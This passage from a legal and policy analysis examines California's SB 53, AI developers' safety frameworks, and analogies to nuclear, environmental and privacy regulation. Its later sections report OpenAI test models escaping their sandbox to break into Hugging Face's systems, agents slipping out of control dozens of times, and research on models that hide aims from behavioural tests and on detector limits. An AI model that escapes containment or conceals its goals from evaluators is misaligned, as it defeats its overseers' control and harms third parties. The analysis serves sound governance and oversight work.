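A very rigid promise can also distort a company's judgment about its own models. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because that might have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A rule against changing the threshold would have strengthened that incentive. The company might have kept the threshold but quietly chosen a test less likely to show that a model had reached it.

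On the other hand, firm commitments have produced real safeguards. Anthropic says its original policy led it to develop better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, which it deployed in May 2025. It also says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. This is Anthropic's account of its own success, but it is plausible, and it suggests that employees work harder to meet a requirement when a launch depends on it.

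Anthropic hopes that public but non-binding goals will have some of the same effect. In February 2026, it set itself the goal of building an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early. That is encouraging, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result. Completing a research project also tests a company's resolve less than delaying a profitable model would.

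Publicity has a mixed record as a restraint. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* and other coverage made Anthropic's change widely known, and the company offered detailed reasons and new reports in return. But the criticism didn't lead it to restore its promise to pause. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding any new reporting. They also thought that a company would face less outcry for reporting an unacceptable risk than for breaking a promise to pause.

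Employees may be a stronger check, because they can object before a change takes effect. Anthropic shares full versions of its risk reports with most of its staff, accepts anonymous complaints about breaches of its policy, and has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep people from raising safety concerns. Such protections depend on the company having staff whose job is to notice problems. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

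Companies sometimes hold back without a rule forcing them to. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on November 30, 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic stopped the general release of new frontier models so that its safety and security measures could catch up. This supports the view that a company's judgment can matter more than its written commitments. But Anthropic is among the leaders, and a company that is behind may feel less able to wait. A Google DeepMind employee quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* asked, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

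## What older laws that bind firms to their own plans show

Regulators were holding companies to their own plans and promises decades before SB 53. Fish processors write food safety plans, nuclear plant operators write emergency plans, and website operators write privacy policies. The history of these rules gives some idea of how well self-written standards work and how a government can stop a company from quietly weakening its own.

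### Two theories of company-written rules

The criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "enforced self-regulation" in 1982 and developed it with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Their system has four parts:

- The government makes each company write rules suited to its own business.
- A regulator approves the rules, or sends them back if they are too weak, and outside groups can comment.
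- A compliance unit inside the company enforces the rules and tells the regulator if managers overrule it.
- The state can punish the company for breaking the rules.

Ayres and Braithwaite thought that rules written by each company would fit its business better than industry-wide rules, that companies could update their own rules faster, and that managers would feel more committed to rules they had written. Supporters of SB 53 make similar arguments. But Ayres and Braithwaite also expected some companies to write rules that helped them evade the law's purpose, and they relied on the regulator's approval to prevent this.

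SB 53 requires companies to write the rules and lets the state punish violations, but no official approves a framework before it takes effect. The Act has only a weak version of the internal compliance unit. A developer must describe how it makes sure staff carry out the framework, and it may not retaliate against protected whistleblowers, but nobody in the company has to tell the state when the chief executive overrules the safety team.

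The approval step also gives companies a reason to write good rules. *Responsive Regulation* describes a regulator that starts with persuasion and escalates to warnings, fines and eventually the loss of a license. If an industry abuses its freedom, the government can replace the companies' rules with its own. California's Attorney General can sue over a broken promise but can't impose a stricter rule on a company that promised too little. Only the Legislature can do that, and developers can lobby against it.

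Cary Coglianese and David Lazer described a broader category in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). They divided a company's work into planning, acting and producing results, any of which a government can regulate. For example, it can make the company study its own risks and write down how it will control them (planning), require a particular filter on a chimney (acting), or limit how much soot comes out (results).

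American food safety rules are a good example of regulating how firms plan. A fish processor has to work out where contamination could enter its process, set limits such as a minimum cooking temperature, check that it meets them and keep records. Officials generally don't approve the plan in advance, but an inspector can visit the plant, read the plan and find it inadequate.

SB 53 is therefore closer to management-based regulation, where prior approval is optional, than to enforced self-regulation. But California also has no inspector whose job is to visit a developer and judge whether its plan is any good.

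Coglianese and Lazer argued that regulating companies' planning makes most sense when the companies differ greatly and the government can't easily measure results. Frontier AI clearly meets the second condition, because nobody can count the catastrophes that a safeguard prevented, but it meets the first less clearly. A state may have thousands of factories making everything from paint to circuit boards, while only a few companies train frontier models, and they do it in broadly similar ways. The case for letting each company write its own standard is therefore somewhat weaker than it was for factories.

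### Did planning laws reduce pollution?

Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) provides the best-known statistical evidence on whether required planning changes behavior. Fourteen American states had passed laws, mostly around the early 1990s, that made factories study their use of toxic chemicals and write plans to reduce it. Most of these laws did not require factories to carry out their plans.

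Bennear used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report how much of certain chemicals they release. She followed about 31,000 manufacturing plants over time and compared how releases changed in states with and without planning laws. This design controls for lasting differences between plants, such as size or age, and for national trends that affected all of them.

Bennear found that planning laws reduced reported chemical releases by roughly 30 percent. Plants under the laws were also more likely to take steps to use fewer toxic chemicals. But she could detect the effect on releases for only about six years after a state adopted its law.

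This is encouraging for SB 53. Just having to write a plan seems to have changed what factories did, and SB 53 also makes developers follow theirs. The effect was also large for a law that critics might dismiss as paperwork.

The study has limits. States that passed planning laws may also have been getting stricter about pollution in other ways. The factories reported their own figures, and had to report a chemical only if they used more than a certain amount of it. A factory that fell just below that amount would seem to have stopped releasing the chemical.

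The effect may have faded because planning uncovers cheap improvements, such as fixing a leak or dropping an unnecessary solvent, and a factory runs out of these after a few years, or because managers started copying the previous year's plan. Both could happen to AI developers, whose frameworks need an annual review.

Factories also had a financial motive that AI developers often lack. Using less solvent saves money, so a plan that identifies ways to do so can pay for itself. Some AI safeguards have a similar benefit, since a developer wants to prevent the theft of its model anyway. But delaying a profitable release costs money even if the company planned for it carefully. Bennear's results are therefore better evidence that frameworks will lead developers to adopt cheap safeguards than that they will lead developers to delay a release.

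### When nobody reviews the plan

A dispute over storm sewers shows what can go wrong when a regulator skips the review. Rain washes motor oil, pesticides, metals and trash off streets into storm sewers, which empty into rivers and lakes. In 1999, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule for small storm sewer systems, most of which local governments run.

The rule let a town apply for coverage under a general permit by filing a notice that described its own pollution program. The program had to address six subjects, including public education, illegal dumping and runoff from construction sites. If the town carried out the program, the rule treated the town as having met all the law's requirements for reducing pollution. The rule didn't require any official to check whether the program was good enough.

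The Ninth Circuit rejected this arrangement in *Environmental Defense Center, Inc. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2003), in a majority opinion by Judge James Browning. The court relied mainly on a provision of the Clean Water Act, 33 U.S.C. § 1342(p)(3)(B)(iii), under which permits for municipal storm sewers must "require controls to reduce the discharge of pollutants to the maximum extent practicable". Under the EPA's rule, a town could misunderstand or misrepresent its situation, propose far less than was practicable and still get its permit.

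Browning called towns' involvement in designing their own programs "laudable", but he held that every such program needed "meaningful review by an appropriate regulating entity". The court also found two violations concerning public participation. Section 1342(j) requires permit applications to be available to the public, and section 1342(a)(1) requires an opportunity for a public hearing. Both provisions applied to the towns' notices because the notices contained the substance of the permits.

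Judge Richard Tallman dissented on these points. He thought the Act was unclear about whether such notices counted as permits, and that the court should have deferred to the EPA's reasonable interpretation. His argument would carry less weight today, because the Supreme Court held in Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024) that courts may not defer to an agency merely because a statute is ambiguous.

Safety advocates would probably fail if they used the decision to challenge SB 53, even though the EPA's six subjects look a lot like the California law's ten. The court found that an agency had disobeyed a statute. It did not find that the Constitution forbids unreviewed plans. Congress had set a standard, "maximum extent practicable", and the EPA had let each town decide for itself whether it met that standard. California's Legislature set no comparable standard for AI safety and told no agency to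 review frameworks, so no agency disobeys the law by leaving them unreviewed.

Another difference is that a developer needs no permit to release a model. A town needs a permit to discharge polluted stormwater, so an official has a natural point at which to review the town's program.

The decision is more useful as a lesson for legislators, because it shows that a reviewer needs a standard to judge plans against. If California required an official's approval for frameworks and changed nothing else, the official could check that a framework covered all ten subjects and contained real procedures. The official would have no legal basis for rejecting a clear but reckless threshold.

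The EPA took 13 years to fix its rule. Under the new version (EPA, 2016), the permitting authority has to set the terms itself, either in a single general permit or in two steps, with extra terms for individual towns in the second. The public can comment and request a hearing in either case. The agency estimated that the change would cost permitting authorities $558,025 to $604,770 a year. Reviewing a handful of AI frameworks would involve much less paperwork, but the state would have to hire people who could judge a virology test or a defense against hackers, and AI companies pay such people very well.

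In the stormwater case, local governments also argued that the rule compelled speech by making them educate the public about stormwater pollution. The court rejected this claim. Browning reasoned that the rule dictated no specific message and left towns free to state their own views, even about the rule itself. This supports California's argument that a company speaks more freely when it chooses the words. But Browning also relied on the fact that the advice about waste disposal was "non-ideological", and in later rulings on social media and climate reports, the Ninth Circuit was much less lenient toward laws that left the wording to the speaker.

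### Nuclear plants and the rule against weakening

Nuclear regulation directly addresses the problem of a company relaxing its own plan. The operator of an American nuclear plant writes an emergency plan, including who takes charge in an accident and how to warn people nearby. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approves the plan when it licenses the plant, and a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(q), governs every later change.

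The operator may change the plan without approval only if its own analysis shows that the change doesn't reduce the plan's effectiveness and the plan still meets the NRC's standards. Under the regulation, a change is a "reduction in effectiveness" if it reduces the operator's capability to perform an emergency planning function, which the NRC defines as a capability or resource needed to prepare for or respond to a radiological emergency. The operator must get the NRC's approval before making such a change, and according to an NRC document, this requires an amendment to the plant's license. The NRC revised these provisions in its *Enhancements to Emergency Preparedness Regulations* (2011).

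For example, a plant that wants to replace its old pagers with phones that work at least as well can write up its analysis and go ahead. But it probably has to get approval before cutting the night crew that would respond to an accident from ten people to seven.

| | Nuclear emergency plan | SB 53 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Change that weakens the plan | NRC approves it first | Company decides alone, then publishes and justifies it within 30 days if it is material |
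| Change that doesn't weaken it | Operator analyzes it, then reports it within 30 days | Same as above |
| Starting point for comparison | A plan that the NRC approved | Whatever the company wrote |

Nuclear operators have 30 days to report changes they have already found harmless, while SB 53 applies the same deadline to changes that could remove a major safeguard.

Some people within nuclear regulation have wanted something closer to California's approach. An undated markup in the NRC's files, *Transformative Change to 10 CFR 50.54(q)*, would have dropped the effectiveness test and let plants make changes without prior approval. Operators would still have had to report each change within 30 days and keep the records for inspectors. The markup is not law, and the NRC kept the idea of a reduction in effectiveness in Part 53, the new reactor rules it published in March 2026.

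On July 1, 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed a broad overhaul of reactor licensing and safety oversight. The proposal includes changes to emergency preparedness, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). The final rule should appear in February 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

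California could adopt the test without the whole licensing system. A developer would have to show that a revision did not weaken its framework, or get permission before relying on the revision. But "effectiveness" would be as hard to judge as whether a modification is material, since experts can disagree about which of two tests is stricter.

A neighboring provision might be easier to adapt. Nuclear plants must also have a quality-assurance program, which is a system for checking that people build and maintain equipment correctly. The NRC lets an operator change its program without approval if the change "does not reduce the commitments" that the agency accepted. A reader can often tell whether a change meets that condition by comparing the old and new programs. Under a similar rule, an AI company that cut a test from 300 questions to 100 would have reduced its commitment, even if it thought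 the 100 questions were better. The rule would be clearer, but companies would need the regulator's approval for some real improvements.

The comparison with nuclear power fails because nobody has decided that an AI developer's original framework is good enough. The NRC has already made that decision about a plant's plan, which is why it can forbid the plant to weaken it. A ban on weakening AI frameworks would lock in a careless developer's low standard and give every developer more reason to promise little. The NRC can also inspect a plant and order it to shut down, whereas SB 53 gives nobody similar power over a developer.

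### Privacy promises and the people who relied on them

The Federal Trade Commission has long held companies to the promises in their privacy policies. It does so under Section 5 of the FTC Act, the statute it used against Wyndham, which bans deceptive business practices as well as unfair ones. Here too the company writes the policy, but the FTC has limited revisions without approving anything in advance.

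Gateway Learning sold the "Hooked on Phonics" reading products. According to the FTC's complaint (2004), its website collected parents' names, addresses, phone numbers and purchase histories, along with their children's ages and genders. The company's policy said it did not sell, rent or loan this information to others. Gateway then rewrote the policy to allow sharing and, the FTC (2004) alleged, applied the new version to information collected under the old one without giving customers additional notice.

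The FTC described its case against Gateway as its first over a material change to a privacy policy. Under the settlement, Gateway gave up the $4,600 it had made by renting out customers' data and agreed not to apply material changes retroactively without consumers' consent. In a letter to Visa, the FTC (2004) explained that this meant opt-in consent, so a customer who ignored an email about the change would not have agreed to it. This consent requirement was much more specific than the security order that failed in LabMD.

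Gateway could still adopt a weaker policy for future customers. Its mistake was to apply that policy to parents who had already shared their information on better terms and could not take it back.

SB 53 has no similar rule for AI. Such a rule would let a developer weaken its framework for future models but hold the developer to the old version for any model it had already tested. Companies could still revise their frameworks as they learned from experience, but they would no longer be tempted to change a threshold because a model had just crossed it.

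But Gateway is weak authority for reading that rule into SB 53. The case settled, so no court ruled on the FTC's theory. The harm also fell on identifiable customers, whereas people who might die in an attack that a model made easier haven't given the developer anything in exchange for its promise, and nobody could ask them all for consent to a change.

Another difference is that Gateway's promise was voluntary. The FTC Act doesn't require ordinary companies to publish a privacy policy, so under that Act a company can avoid being held to one by not publishing it. SB 53 removes that choice, but California had already done the same for privacy. Its Online Privacy Protection Act, which took effect in July 2004, requires commercial websites that collect personal information from Californians to post a privacy policy, and it makes certain violations of that policy illegal. The policy must also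 describe how the company will notify people of material changes. This is probably the California law most similar to SB 53, though it mostly requires companies to disclose facts about their own data practices rather than make predictions about disasters.

The $4,600 is a less serious threat to a company than the civil penalties it can face if it later violates an FTC order. Facebook agreed in 2012 to an order over its privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. SB 53 does not similarly increase the penalties a company faces after its first violation. New York and Illinois do, to a limited extent, by setting a higher maximum fine for later violations.

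### Promises that courts treat as aspirations

Under securities law, a company can publish a document full of promises and still owe investors very little. Shareholders often sue after a scandal, arguing that the company's code of ethics misled them about how its leaders behaved, but courts often reject these claims.

Hewlett-Packard had promoted its high ethical standards after a spying scandal in 2006. Its chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 after the company concluded that he had violated its code of conduct, and the share price fell. A union retirement fund sued for securities fraud. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Retail Wholesale Union v. Hewlett-Packard Co* (2017), finding no material misrepresentation and no misleading omission that could support the claim. It treated the code as a statement of how the company wanted people to behave, not a guarantee that everyone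 would.

The reasoning is sensible for a code of ethics. Investors know that every large company has employees who break its rules. Securities regulations also require public companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for senior officers, and to explain why if they don't. If each violation of the code counted as fraud, the companies with the most demanding codes would face the most lawsuits.

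An AI developer could try the same defense by calling its framework a set of goals. That defense shouldn't work against a charge of failing to follow the framework, because SB 53 makes compliance a legal duty. No similar law required Hewlett-Packard to follow every sentence of its code. To prove that charge, the state would not have to show that anyone was misled.

The defense could help more against a charge of making a materially false or misleading statement, because a judge might adopt the securities courts' view that reasonable people don't rely on vague language. The Attorney General would therefore usually do better to allege that a company broke a specific promise than that its framework gave a false impression.

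But courts don't excuse everything in a corporate code. In 2018, a federal judge in New York let investors pursue a claim against the jewelry company Signet partly over its code of conduct. The investors alleged that Signet tolerated widespread sexual harassment while its code made fairly concrete statements about how it treated employees. The judge thought those statements could mislead investors if the company did the opposite.

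Shareholders also face obstacles that California's Attorney General would not. The Ninth Circuit applied special rules that require investors to describe an alleged fraud in detail before they can obtain documents from the company. SB 53 contains no such requirement, and the Attorney General can investigate before suing.

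## Whether breaches can be found, and what state-set rules would add

California's Attorney General can investigate a developer before suing it, but someone first has to notice that something is wrong. SB 53 doesn't require developers to hire auditors, and the state has no inspectors to send. The law relies mostly on documents that developers write and on people who choose to report problems.

### Who would notice a broken promise

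Published documents have been the most productive source so far. The Midas Project based both of its 2026 accusations against OpenAI on them.

Readers can spot a possible breach by comparing a company's framework with its reports. If the framework promises a virology test and the report on a new model leaves it out, any careful reader can ask why. But if the company writes that it ran the test, a reader can't tell whether the staff stopped after twenty questions, or ran it five times and reported the least alarming score.

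The confidential summaries of risk from internal use cover models that outsiders never see. But companies send them to the Office of Emergency Services, not the Attorney General, and can summarize only the risks they have noticed.

Employees can see much more, and SB 53 protects those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General if they reasonably believe the company has violated the Act, or that a catastrophic risk makes its activities a specific and substantial danger to the public. A programmer with no safety duties who overhears that a team skipped a test falls outside this protection, although California's general whistleblower law would probably help. Any employee would need to know what the framework promises, which is harder when a company revises it several times a year.

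How much a fine deters a company depends on the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 10 percent, California's maximum fine of $1 million outweighs savings of up to $100,000 from skipping a promised step, leaving aside bad publicity and other lawsuits. An audit that caught every violation would raise that threshold to the full $1 million. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes, so even perfect detection would not make the fine alone a good reason to delay a launch.

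### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to California Attorney General Rob Bonta, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored warning signs in the preceding weeks. An employee or an auditor might have caught those signs, but if the company missed them, its own summary would have left them out.

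The state concluded that the break-in didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons. SB 53 requires reports only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

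The point about harm is mostly right. The Act lists autonomous cyberattacks as one kind of incident, but this one came nowhere near 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The point about evaluations is more doubtful. SB 53 also makes developers report some deception by their models, even if nobody is hurt, except in tests designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill, and nobody told the models to leave the test environment, so that exception arguably didn't apply. OpenAI could answer that breaking through a control isn't the same as deceiving anyone. The state's reading is defensible, but it depends on statutory terms that the Legislature didn't define.

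A report would have had limited value to the public anyway, because it would have gone only to the Office of Emergency Services. The company disclosed the incident voluntarily, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar ones days later, according to The Next Web. OpenAI has since told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If most of those events also fell below the threshold, the reporting system was not capturing the kind of near miss that regulators in other industries use to prevent accidents.

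It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke a promise in its framework. Three commitments could be relevant:

- The Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misalignment during "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cybersecurity capability. OpenAI could reply that a test isn't a deployment.
- The Frontier Governance Framework commits the company to assess each new model for loss of control and assign it a risk tier. Forlini found no published tier for GPT-5.6, and a version of that model took part in the break-in.
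- SB 53 makes every large developer describe how it manages the risk of an internal model getting around oversight. Whatever OpenAI wrote on that subject binds it.

The missing risk tier is the easiest of these to investigate, because OpenAI either assigned one or didn't. The state wouldn't have to prove that the omission caused the attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI violated its internal policies, though the opening paragraphs of his complaint don't identify them. If any of those policies is part of the framework that binds OpenAI under SB 53, the same facts could support a fine under that law.

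### Why the Attorney General used other laws

Bonta had opened a formal investigation by early September. At the end of that month he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in November under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

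These laws have practical advantages over SB 53. Neither requires harm on a catastrophic scale. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk, while the unfair competition law covers misleading statements to the public about any business practice. Bonta can therefore argue that OpenAI misled people by promising strictly controlled tests, without proving that the tests could have caused a catastrophe. He also doesn't have to settle what OpenAI's framework means.

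The remedies differ too. SB 53 offers only a fine, whereas Bonta's complaint asks for an injunction and an order to abate the alleged nuisance. *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) argues for such orders on the grounds that the public shouldn't have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. Money was probably not the main reason for the suit, because penalties under the unfair competition law are capped at $2,500 per violation, though a court can count a great many violations.

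Officials elsewhere invoked similar laws. On August 3, fifteen attorneys general, led by Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI that it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy statutes. None of their states has a framework law. They told the company to preserve its records, including all its policies on the safety of evaluations, and to protect whistleblowers (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They also asked OpenAI to stop such tests until it showed that it could control them.

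Bonta also had leverage over OpenAI that he lacks over other developers. In October 2025, after investigating the company's restructuring for a year and a half, he announced that he had won concessions from it. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), from the California Attorney General's Office, lists among them a commitment that "safety will be prioritized". The agreement is binding and requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a summary of Politico's reporting in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

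A negotiated agreement avoids two weaknesses of SB 53. OpenAI signed its agreement so that it could complete a restructuring it wanted, so a compelled-speech objection would be weak, much as it was for the newspapers that promised Dan Cohen anonymity. And while a developer can rewrite its framework alone, it normally needs the other party's consent to change a signed agreement. But "prioritized" is at least as vague as "reasonable care", and the state can make such an agreement only with a company that needs something from the state.

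In November, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the unfair competition law rather than wait for the state to act. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) asserts that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent further harm. To sue under this law, private groups must show that they lost money or property, which won't be easy here.

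If they overcome that obstacle, such groups might be able to enforce a developer's framework. A breach of SB 53 could count as an "unlawful" practice in their case too, since plaintiffs can often base these claims on statutes that give private parties no right to sue. The groups couldn't collect SB 53's fines, but they could ask a judge to order a company to keep its promise. The company would argue that the Legislature meant to leave enforcement of SB 53 to the Attorney General.

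### OpenAI's request

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed in 2025. It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, not just after release, and to maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks.

The request would have added state-set duties to a law that mostly lets companies set their own. A developer couldn't remove a statutory monitoring duty by editing its framework. Requiring monitoring would also compel almost no speech, because monitoring is conduct.

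But the state's wording would then matter more. OpenAI proposed to define a serious incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack but may be too narrow, since it would exclude a model that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing any records. The word "could" also makes it too broad, because almost any attempt to guess a password could succeed.

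Some observers doubted OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the costs could form a "moat" protecting established companies from newer ones. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules a year earlier. The concern is weaker for SB 53 as it stands, because its framework duty exempts smaller companies, but it would matter if legislators lowered the revenue threshold. Kimura also accepted that the protections might be necessary. Nathan Calvin of Encode found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny" but welcomed the company's acknowledgment that a model can be dangerous before release.

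The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, leaving very little time to amend the law. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that by September 15, Governor Newsom had signed several of the year's other AI bills, including some on independent audits, and had yet to decide on others. An audit law helps enforce frameworks only if it requires frontier developers to give auditors access. On September 18, Newsom called for two AI safety requirements, but neither candidate to succeed him would commit to them, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026).

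Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, seems to have changed his emphasis. In July, he told KQED that the law was still strong, though unfinished. By September, according to Pho, he was arguing that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. But the Hugging Face attack might not have met that bill's definition of critical harm either.

### Federal commitments

The federal government has pursued audits through voluntary agreements. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general). In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31.

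Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before anyone has to settle what the auditors should check. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company could drop its auditor without being fined, although it might be liable for misleading the public if it pretended the audits were continuing.

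Rep. Ted Lieu's *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill* describes a firmer federal proposal. The bill would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records, including model weights and automatic logs. This would fill a gap in California's SB 53, which requires a developer to keep the full text of documents it redacts but doesn't specifically require it to keep the records that would show what a model did.

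### A limit set by the state

In December, Bonta and state senator Josh Becker proposed a bill that would depart much further from SB 53. Becker's December 4 statement, *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*, presents the bill as a way to make safety keep pace with innovation. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* compares the bill's limits to speed limits.

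The Keeping Human Control of AI Act would cap the share of computing power that the largest labs can devote to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), it targets the five fastest-moving labs. The Office of Emergency Services would adjust the caps every quarter, and the labs would have to file independently verified safety reports every month.

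A numerical cap is harder to apply than the twelve-inch limit on lawn height because it is harder to decide what to measure. Suppose the cap is 20 percent of a lab's computing power, and the lab has 100 units. AI agents use 12 units to design experiments on the next model, and the experiments themselves use another 15. If only the agents' own work counts, the lab is at 12 percent and complies, but if the experiments count too, it is at 27 percent and has broken the law. A definition could settle this case, but engineers would soon produce another, such as a coding assistant that helps with both research and customer billing.

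The state would also have to explain how it decides which labs are moving fastest. If this depended on an official's impression, the bill would risk the arbitrary enforcement that the vagueness doctrine is meant to prevent. SB 53's thresholds for computing power and revenue are cruder but easier to check.

The cap would not force anyone to speak. xAI might still challenge it, because the company regards its choices in developing Grok as expressive, but a limit on computing power applies regardless of a model's output. The monthly reports are more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge. A report of how much computing power a lab used resembles a factory's report of its emissions, but a forecast of when AI might escape human control resembles the climate predictions that the Ninth Circuit found troubling.

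The bill would also move the power to revise from the company to the state. A lab overtaken by a rival couldn't loosen the cap in response. The Office of Emergency Services could tighten the cap within three months of learning about a new danger, but it could also loosen the cap under pressure from the industry. A lab planning a six-month project might face two changes before it finished.

California lawmakers introduced a package of AI bills on December 7 that also includes safety standards, a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to keep the ability to shut a model down. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended SB 53 to require only that developers disclose whether they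 could, and shutdown isn't among the ten subjects in the final law. The SB 1047 requirement would have regulated what a company can do and compelled no speech, while the 2025 version would have compelled one factual sentence, which a company could have satisfied by writing "no".

### What an auditor can check

Audits could help the state find breaches. An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework by looking at test records, interviewing staff and seeing who approved a release. Checking whether a model is safe is a different job, because it means answering a scientific question that the company's own researchers may not be able to answer.

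Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, explain why the scientific job is so difficult. Most tests examine what a model does. A model that has a hidden aim but behaves well whenever it is tested will get the same results as a model with no such aim, so more tests of the same kind can't tell them apart.

They use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to produce the evidence a law relies on and the access outside checkers have. They give SB 53 their worst rating and write that it "kept the claims and dropped the teeth" of SB 1047. This seems a little unfair. SB 53 has civil penalties, and it requires a developer to explain how it manages the risk that a model has hidden aims, not to prove that it has none. An auditor could compare that explanation with what the company does. The gap would be a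 bigger problem for a stricter law that banned deceptive models outright.

Looking inside a model may eventually help detect breaches. Seth and Sankarapu cite research in which simple detectors, trained on a model's internal activity, caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. That accuracy would not be enough to prove a violation. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, a detector checking 100,000 responses would catch at most 99 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The researchers also needed access to the model's internals, which independent checkers seldom get.

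The supply of auditors is another problem. In a review of OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology pointed out that there are not yet agreed methods for measuring the most serious risks, or a body of certified assessors. It suggested that with only about five leading labs, government staff might do the work faster and more independently than a new private industry. If California took that approach, it would have to pay for experts whom the labs also want to hire.

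### Adding a minimum

Audits may also compel more speech. SB 1047, as the California Legislature summarized it, combined an auditor's report with the statement of compliance to the Attorney General. A legislature doesn't need both. If an independent auditor reports that a company skipped two of its twelve tests, the state learns about the breach without making an executive sign a statement.

Requiring developers to publish audit findings is harder to defend than requiring a confidential report to the state. Illinois will make developers publish a summary of their audits, so a company may have to post criticism it disputes. A court would probably be fairly tolerant of this requirement when the finding is factual, such as that staff skipped a test, but a finding that the company's attitude to risk is irresponsible would look more like the conflict minerals label, which implied moral blame.

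The same distinction applies to minimum contents for frameworks. A legislature could require every framework to name its virology test, give the score that triggers extra safeguards and identify who makes the final decision. These details would make breaches much easier to detect, and most of them describe company procedure. Requiring a company to state how many deaths it would tolerate for a given benefit would also be useful to readers, but it would compel the kind of value judgment that caused legal trouble for California's climate law.

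More detailed state rules may still be challenged as vague. California's training-data law lists twelve topics for disclosure, and xAI attacked it as both vague and compelled speech. According to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026), the state replied that the law requires only factual, commercial information and gives companies enough guidance.

A legislature could avoid much of this by writing the minimum as a rule about conduct. Requiring developers to test every model before release for whether it can help with biological weapons compels no speech, unlike requiring them to publish a description of how they test. The conduct rule is also harder to satisfy with clever drafting. But the state would have to define "test" and "help", and developers would have a better reason to complain that the wording is unclear, because they would no longer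 have chosen it themselves.

### Three designs compared

In the earlier hypothetical, a developer's model scored 68 percent on a virology test, above the 60 percent limit in the developer's framework. If the only standard that applies is the one the developer wrote, it can raise the limit to 75 percent and release the model.

A state minimum could be based on the idea behind the Gateway Learning settlement and forbid a developer to apply a looser limit to a model it has already tested. An auditor could then compare the date of the test with the date of the change. The developer could still set the limit at 75 percent before testing its next model.

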